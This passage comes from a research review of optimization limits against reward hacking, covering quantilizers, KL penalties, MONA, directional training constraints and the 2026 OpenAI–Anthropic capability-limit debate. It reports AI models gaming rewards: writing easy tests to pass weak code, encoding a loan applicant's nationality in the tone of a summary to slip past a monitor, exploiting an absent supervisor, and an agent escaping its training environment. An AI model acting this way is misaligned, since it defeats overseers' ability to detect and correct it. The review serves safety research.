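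The 2022 experiment did not yield a clear rule for how the results depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution. Their upper limit on the average improvement is

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here, *K* is the allowed divergence in nats, *M* is the number of comparisons, *σ* is the standard deviation of answer quality, and *p* is the chance that an answer is relevant to a new prompt. The smaller of the two terms inside the minimum sets the limit. If *pM* is 1,000, the data term is 7.6, so allowing more than 7.6 nats of divergence cannot raise the limit above 3.9σ. If *pM* is a million, the data term is 14.5 and the limit is 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data therefore roughly doubles the useful divergence but raises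 the limit on improvement by only 38%.

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the 2022 experiment with newer models. The gold standard was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly in line with √ln *M*. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fitted about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula.

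The theory explains why improvement levels off, but not why quality then falls. The proof that designers can get close to the limit uses a proxy that scores every answer at its expected quality given the data. Optimizing further against such a proxy doesn't help, but it does no harm. Real reward models can overrate answers unlike any they were trained on, and a search can then find those answers.

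### Limits on choosing among answers

Best-of-N already limits optimization. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the N that the model writes, so no answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was without selection. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1/N of answers has the same cap. Optimization within this cap can still do harm if N is large enough.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalize atypical answers. They train a small network on the model's ordinary answers to predict how the reward model represents each answer internally. The network predicts less accurately for unfamiliar kinds of answer, so its error measures how atypical an answer is. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and picks the answer with the highest result. This resembles Gillen's suggestion that a system should be less certain the further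 a situation is from its training examples.

The experiments tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter language model on school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard). The penalty network was trained only on arithmetic. Each cell in the table below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best value of N, then at N = 512.

| How the system chooses | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
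|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on arithmetic. The paper describes arithmetic accuracy as rising steadily with N, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On the two harder tests, the system did best without the reward model's score. At N = 512 on BIG-Bench Hard, adding that score to the penalty halved accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%.

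The version that uses the penalty alone still optimizes hard, because it picks the most typical of 512 answers. It uses a different proxy, typicality, which happened to be more reliable on these tests. Part of that reliability may come from formatting. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 answers, even though it lacked the required final line. The penalty moved that solution down to 996th and moved a short, correct solution with the right format up from 976th to first. Typicality may be a much worse proxy when a good answer has to be unusual.

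Developers also optimize the prompts they give a model, and a score can mislead them there too. Wahi describes a system for finding and explaining defects. An automatic revision of its prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for the explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. Limiting how many words a revision may change would give little protection, because one line can substantially change a model's behaviour.

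### Limits on the direction of training

In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) restrict the direction in which a model's weights move during training, whereas a KL penalty restricts how far its behaviour moves. They first train the model briefly on clean examples and find the main directions in which its weights change. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies in those directions. For example, if there were only one such direction, and an update would move the weights 3 units along it and 4 units at right angles to it, the method would keep only the 3 units along it.

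The idea came from comparing a clean training run with one that led to reward hacking. Between steps 20 and 80, the main direction of change stayed fairly constant in the clean run, with an average similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical). In the other run, the similarity was about 0.2 lower.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter model, which they trained on about 24,000 mathematics problems with a loophole that let it earn the reward without solving them. The true reward was the model's score on problems without the loophole. Gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization are two existing ways to make training more stable.

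| Training method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

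Every run also had a weak KL penalty, but the first three methods still fell to zero. In this case, the outcome depended on which changes the limit allowed.

The versions with five and ten directions delayed reward hacking but may not have prevented it. Deng and colleagues report that these versions showed none for about 200 steps. If their batch size counts individual answers, as is common, the two passes covered by the table take about 190 steps, so the table may end just before reward hacking starts. The version with one direction did not reach the same level of hacking within 400 steps.

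The method also needs clean examples, which contain information about what the designers want. The comparison does not include a model trained only on those examples, so it is unclear how much the restricted reinforcement learning added. Deng and colleagues call the study preliminary, and it covers one model and one kind of loophole.

### Limits on planning horizon

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. This is how a system learns to plan, but it can also teach the system to spend early steps setting up a trick that pays off at the end. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that incentive. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the system learns to maximize

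immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer, a person or another model, approves actions based on how useful they seem for the rest of the task. Any foresight that training rewards therefore comes from the overseer's judgement, not from the actions' later results.

One test of MONA is a simple grid game in which a robot is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The robot earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. Suppose the intended solution takes 10 steps and earns 0.90. If the robot first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes into the hole, which might take 30 steps and earn 1.70. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the push that blocked the camera with some of the reward for the extra box. Under MONA, that push earns no immediate reward, and an overseer who sees no use for it won't approve it.

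The other two tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, and had two steps each:

- **Writing code.** The model first wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model rewarded each test for being valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem the tests covered.
- **Reviewing loans.** The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

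With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests and then poor code that passed them. The code earned a high reward but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code. In the loan task, the ordinarily trained model learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. Changing only the nationality on an application changed this model's decisions, but not those of the model trained with MONA.

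Both methods used the same rewards, so the improvement must come from the shorter horizon. This is the clearest evidence here that a limit can reduce reward hacking without a better objective. Unlike the KL penalty in the 2022 experiment, the shorter horizon also improved the true result, because it removed the incentive for a particular kind of hack instead of slowing all learning equally.

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with the actual result of having a fixed copy of the model finish the task. The model being trained learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summary, and the hidden use of nationality returned. The overseer's approval therefore has to reflect whether a plan seems good, not whether it earned a high reward. The approval does not have to be very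 accurate, since noisy approval still allowed good behaviour in the grid game, although the researchers had to let the system plan more than one step ahead.

MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, for example, the model could write a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. Training also still rewards the model for misleading the overseer about a single action, so designers have to keep each step small enough for the overseer to judge. MONA removes an incentive that training would otherwise create, but a model might still acquire long-term goals in some other way and pursue them.

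### When a model settles on the wrong strategy

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses grid games turned into text to test whether capable models start to exploit proxies almost as soon as they encounter them. The model receives a reward, while a score hidden from it measures what the designers want. The prompts describe the possible moves but not the goal.

In the game Boat Race, a model earns points by crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. It is meant to complete laps, but it can also earn points by stepping on and off a single tile. In Absent Supervisor, taking a shortcut is penalized only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden score always includes the penalty. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these games.

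| Game and model size | Observed reward after training | Hidden score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 and 14 billion | about 22 | about 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion (two of three runs) | about 25 | about 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | about 40 | about 25 |

The models showed no such gap before training. All the runs included a KL penalty. The researchers also tried giving credit for individual steps, prompting the models to explore, showing them more of their past moves and rewarding randomness, but none of these closed the gap.

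Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reward hacking is "a structural consequence of optimizing proxy objectives with capable models". Absent Supervisor supports this because the shortcut earns more observed reward, although the 14-billion-parameter model's hidden score still rose during training, from close to the minimum to about 25. Boat Race is weaker evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48, so completing laps earns at least as much observed reward as the trick. The trained models missed this strategy because they found the trick first and stopped exploring. A broader search might have fixed the problem, but a tighter limit on optimization would not.

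A clearer goal helped only partly. When the researchers told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score in Boat Race rose from −9 to 22 without further training. That was less than half of what the Thinking model achieved with no stated goal. A good hidden score can also be misleading. In a game that tests whether a model accepts being switched off, the Thinking model scored very well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

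### Keeping several quantities in balance

Some failures occur without training on a proxy. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) asked two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, to manage simple simulations for 100 steps, with ten trials per model. In one simulation, the model had to keep two quantities near their targets, much as an animal balances food and water. In another, it had to divide its effort between two goals with diminishing returns. The models saw the full history of their actions and a separate reward for each objective.

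These rewards heavily penalised extreme behaviour. In the balancing task, a model earned 1 point for each unit consumed but lost 200 points for each step it was 20 units above a target. The models generally managed a single quantity well. With two, they often behaved sensibly for tens of steps, then began to push one quantity far beyond its target or to neglect the other.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare this drift to a runaway optimizer, and note that it began long before the history filled the models' context windows. They also suggest that some of the apparent maximizing might come from the models copying their own earlier actions. A model that happens to consume a little more for a few steps may continue the pattern whatever the reward. In a third task, harvesting a renewable resource, however, GPT-4o mini let the stock grow to its maximum and then took too little, often in repetitive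 cycles.

The method of Heitzig and his collaborators calculates each action so that the result matches a target on average. The models in BioBlue received their target only as an instruction, and they did not reliably keep to it. A bounded goal in a prompt is therefore a poor substitute for a limit built into how a system chooses its actions.

### Whether better objectives do more

None of these studies compares the best available limit with the best available improvement to the objective. Their results suggest that which approach works better depends on what is wrong with the reward. When a reward model has too little training data, more comparisons help, and a KL penalty mainly limits the damage. When a reward hack takes several steps, training with a shorter horizon can prevent it without changing the rewards. When the proxy ranks answers badly from the start, as the reward model did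 on BIG-Bench Hard, the best remedy is to replace it. Kutasov and colleagues sharply reduced misbehaviour by training on principles, but nobody has tested a limit such as MONA on the same scenarios.

All these experiments tested systems much weaker than the powerful AI that the two approaches are meant to make safe. The researchers could also use a true score to see when optimization had gone too far. Yu and colleagues, for example, found the best strength for their penalty by checking which answers were correct. Developers would have no such check on a system whose work people cannot evaluate. MONA is meant for systems whose plans people do not understand, but its tests involved tricks that the researchers could recognize.

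Average scores also reveal little about rare disasters. Aouad and colleagues tested their proxies on about a million answers, too few to rule out a harm that occurs once in a million. A powerful system that acts in the world might need to cause harm far less often than that. It might also behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested, which is hard to study in models that do not do this.

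It is also unclear how the results change with model size. In the 2022 experiment, language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same divergence, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model any sooner. The gridworld study found hacking at every size up to 14 billion parameters. Both studies used models far smaller than today's leading ones, and neither included a model that could plan around its overseers.

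Wang and colleagues conclude from their review that weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward, and that reshaping a reward, for instance by capping it, does not make it withstand excessive optimization. Better but still imperfect rewards also seem to fail under excessive optimization, since the larger reward models of 2022 still followed a curve that eventually turns down. They recommend using both kinds of protection together. The formula from Aouad and colleagues also supports combining them, because increasing the larger of its two terms, the data and the allowed divergence, does not raise the limit on improvement.

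## What a limit costs

Developers already use the KL penalty and early stopping, which have few drawbacks for them. They might refuse a stricter limit even if it worked, because their systems would immediately work more slowly and make worse plans, while much of the benefit of preventing accidents would go to other people. If customers then moved to a competitor whose system had no limit, the developer that adopted one would lose money without making anyone safer.

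The loss would be greatest on work that people cannot do. Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of superintelligence lies in such work and depends on goals that reward outcomes. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. Limiting a system to something close to what people would have done gives up some of that advantage.

### Which limits are worth their cost

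*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from highly capable AI. It sorts limits on optimization by what they restrict and includes a judgement on their costs.

| What the limit restricts | Example | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of optimization | Satisficers and quantilizers | Significant, and probably not worth paying |
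| Certainty | Plans that hold up when the system's beliefs are wrong | Significant in the purest versions, but researchers may be able to reduce it a great deal |
| Planning horizon | Short-horizon training, such as MONA | A simple version may leave the system unable to plan far ahead, but an overseer's approval can supply some foresight |

Some researchers reject limits on how hard a system optimizes in general, because such limits weaken all of its planning and execution. A quantilizer, for example, passes over the best plan even when that plan is harmless.

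Their example of the second kind is minimax regret. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan for the actual situation. The system picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. Suppose a painting robot is 90% sure that a car has ordinary paint, but the car may instead have a delicate finish.

| Plan | Value on ordinary paint | Value on a delicate finish | Largest regret |
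|---|---|---|---|
| Sand and spray | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Paint by brush | 7 | 6 | 3 |

The robot chooses the brush. If its 90% estimate is accurate, it gives up 2.1 on average, because spraying has an expected value of 9 and brushing has 6.9. If it was badly wrong about the paint, using the brush saves the car.

The third kind may still work when a system is more capable than its overseer. Shah and colleagues point out that programmers can often recognize that a test covers an important case even if they couldn't have thought of the test themselves.

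Shah and colleagues argue for their verdict on blanket limits but don't present measurements to support it. They add that, MONA aside, researchers have not tried most of these methods on leading systems. The verdict also depends on how one measures performance. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, picking from the top 10% looked slightly worse than taking the best plan but had a far better net result. A blanket limit reduces what people actually get only where the goal is accurate enough for a harder search to help. That is true of a lot of ordinary work, so the verdict seems right for everyday products. It is less convincing for the powerful systems with doubtful goals that the limit is meant for.

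Another way to restrict the kind of optimization is to give systems well-defined tasks and fixed resources. Shah and colleagues think this arguably gives up little, because inventing cures or fixing the climate takes deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. Gillen and his co-author expected such work to require a system to overcome many new obstacles, which is harder to fit inside a well-defined task. Users may also grow impatient with an assistant's questions once it usually gets things right, even if they put up with them while it was unreliable.

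### Hard tasks use up the guarantee

A quantilizer's guarantee weakens as its task gets harder, because *q* has to be about as small as the share of plans that would work. If that share is one in a billion, the expected unnoticed damage can be up to a billion times that of the base distribution, or $10 million if an ordinary plan does one cent of damage on average.

Choosing a larger *q* and trying repeatedly does not help. The table assumes that the solutions rank highest and that the system carries out plans until one works.

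| *q* | Average number of attempts | Largest rise in hidden cost per attempt | Largest rise over all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 10^−8 | 10 | 100 million | 1 billion |
| 10^−6 | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 (imitation) | 1 billion | 1 | 1 billion |

The last row shows that people who tried a billion ordinary plans would also do a billion plans' worth of damage. But they could stop after the first accident, whereas a quantilizer with a tiny *q* may do that much damage in one attempt.

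In the worst case, the expected harm rises a billionfold. If harmful plans are no more common among the solutions than among other plans, it does not rise, but designers usually cannot check this. They can lower the maximum increase by finding a better base distribution. If one in 10,000 plans from specialists would work, the maximum falls to 10,000-fold, provided that the designers trust the specialists' plans as much as they trusted the ordinary ones.

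They can also divide the task. Suppose it has nine stages, one in ten plans works at each stage, and people can recognize success before moving on. The system can then use a *q* of 0.1 at every stage, and harm from any single stage rises at most tenfold. But harm that needs a particular combination of choices across stages, like the leak from the ten valves, can still become a billion times as likely.

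Hard search is much safer when designers can state exactly what they want. The clearest case is a mathematical proof written in a formal language. A proof checker tests whether every step follows from the rules of logic. A proof that passes establishes the theorem as stated, however strange it looks and however many candidates the system tried, so the search has no scoring error to exploit. In 2026, AI systems settled long-open problems with the help of very large searches, and proof checkers confirmed the results. A limit that kept those systems close to what mathematicians ordinarily try might have prevented the discoveries without making the proofs any more reliable.

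The goal specifies exactly only what counts as a proof. Designers can formalize the wrong statement, and the checker does not examine how the system obtained its computing power. An agent that maximizes its chance of finding a proof has the same reason to acquire resources as the robot that wanted to be certain its car was pink. Designers could leave its search for proofs unlimited and limit only its other actions. This would sacrifice much less performance than a blanket limit, but few goals allow it. A program can pass all its tests and still be wrong in a case they omitted, and no checker can certify that a drug is safe.

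### A dial between safety and capability

Many limits have a setting that designers must choose, such as *q* for a quantilizer, *β* for a KL penalty or *μ* for an impact penalty. One objection to such limits is that the setting trades safety against capability, so people have to be persuaded to keep it safe. Developers can see the capability they gain by loosening the limit, but not the added risk.

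A theory could answer this objection by showing where the dial should be. The example of 1,000 plans is simple enough to work out. The average visible value of the top fraction *q* is about 100 − 50*q*. If *k* is the expected hidden loss of a plan picked at random, the hidden loss after quantilizing is at most *k*/*q*. The guaranteed value is therefore

100 − 50*q* − *k*/*q*,

which is highest when *q* = √(*k*/50). With *k* at 1, this gives the figure of about 14% from earlier. A developer who turned the dial further towards capability would be guaranteed less of what it wanted, so it would have no reason to do so.

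The hard part is then estimating *k*. The next table shows what happens if *k* is actually 1 but the designers set *q* using a different estimate.

| Estimate of *k* | Resulting *q* | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.14% | −607 |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 29 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 82 |
| 1 (correct) | 14% | 86 |
| 4 | 28% | 82 |
| 100 | 100% | 49 |

An estimate of the hidden loss that is wrong by a factor of four in either direction does little harm. Greatly overestimating the loss only leads designers to imitate the base distribution, but greatly underestimating it can leave them far worse off than if they had done nothing. A rough theory would therefore be useful as long as it tended to overestimate the loss rather than underestimate it. Gillen's rule and the geometric stopping rule are attempts at such a theory in more general settings.

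Such a theory removes the temptation only if the developer bears the hidden loss. If most of the loss falls on other people, the setting that is best for the developer still favors capability too much, and changing it would take a law or an agreement.

Ideally, a system would need no adjustable limit because it would directly optimize for what people mean, and any departure from that design would obviously make it worse. Goal alignment aims to build such a system. This may not be achievable, and neither may a complete theory of where to set a limit. Even then, an adjustable limit could be worth having as a backup.

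### Limits on what a system is able to do

The limits described so far restrict how a system chooses among its possible actions. Since November 2026, leading AI companies have been debating a limit on capability, which restricts what a system is able to do. A very capable quantilizer would satisfy the first kind of limit but might exceed a capability limit. A weak maximizer would stay within a capability limit while violating the first kind, and would still exploit every error it could find in its goal. A capability limit is a form of the stunting that Bostrom described, except that several companies would adopt it together, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage.

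On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. They write that in September, after an agent escaped from its training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They do not say where the first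 limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

The suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that actually come next in a document. The model's loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which is 1.39. Its perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

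A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that modern AI methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data, so progress in prediction is the key to understanding progress in AI. He also published OpenAI's figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

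In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluator METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Their figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that the company had kept out of training. A limit set 0.1 below the current loss would give safety researchers less than eight months at the new pace, compared with about four and a half years at the old one.

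Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks.

Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and misses the reinforcement learning that follows. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply to OpenAI's proposal, gives Kaplan's figures. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on this measure despite coming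 almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might therefore have done little to slow OpenAI down until late 2025.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily cheat by changing their training in ways that worsen the measured loss without weakening the model. This is adversarial Goodhart, with the developer exploiting the proxy. Perplexity may have tracked capability as well as it did partly because nobody had a reason to make it look worse. Honest developers would also find it hard to agree on one number because, as Mowshowitz explains, scores vary with a model's training data and with how it divides text into tokens. He still considers perplexity highly useful, at first mainly for comparing a company's successive models.

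The third drawback is the most relevant to limiting optimization. If companies could not improve pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A limit on pretraining could therefore increase the optimization pressure on imperfect rewards that a KL penalty or MONA tries to contain. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Kaplan also warned that companies could use the time before the next threshold to find better ways to train models.

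Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. Measuring overall capability would close the gap that reinforcement learning leaves. Measuring the ability to evade monitoring is close to the condition OpenAI wants for its first threshold, so the two companies disagree more about which number should trigger a limit than about what the limit should protect.
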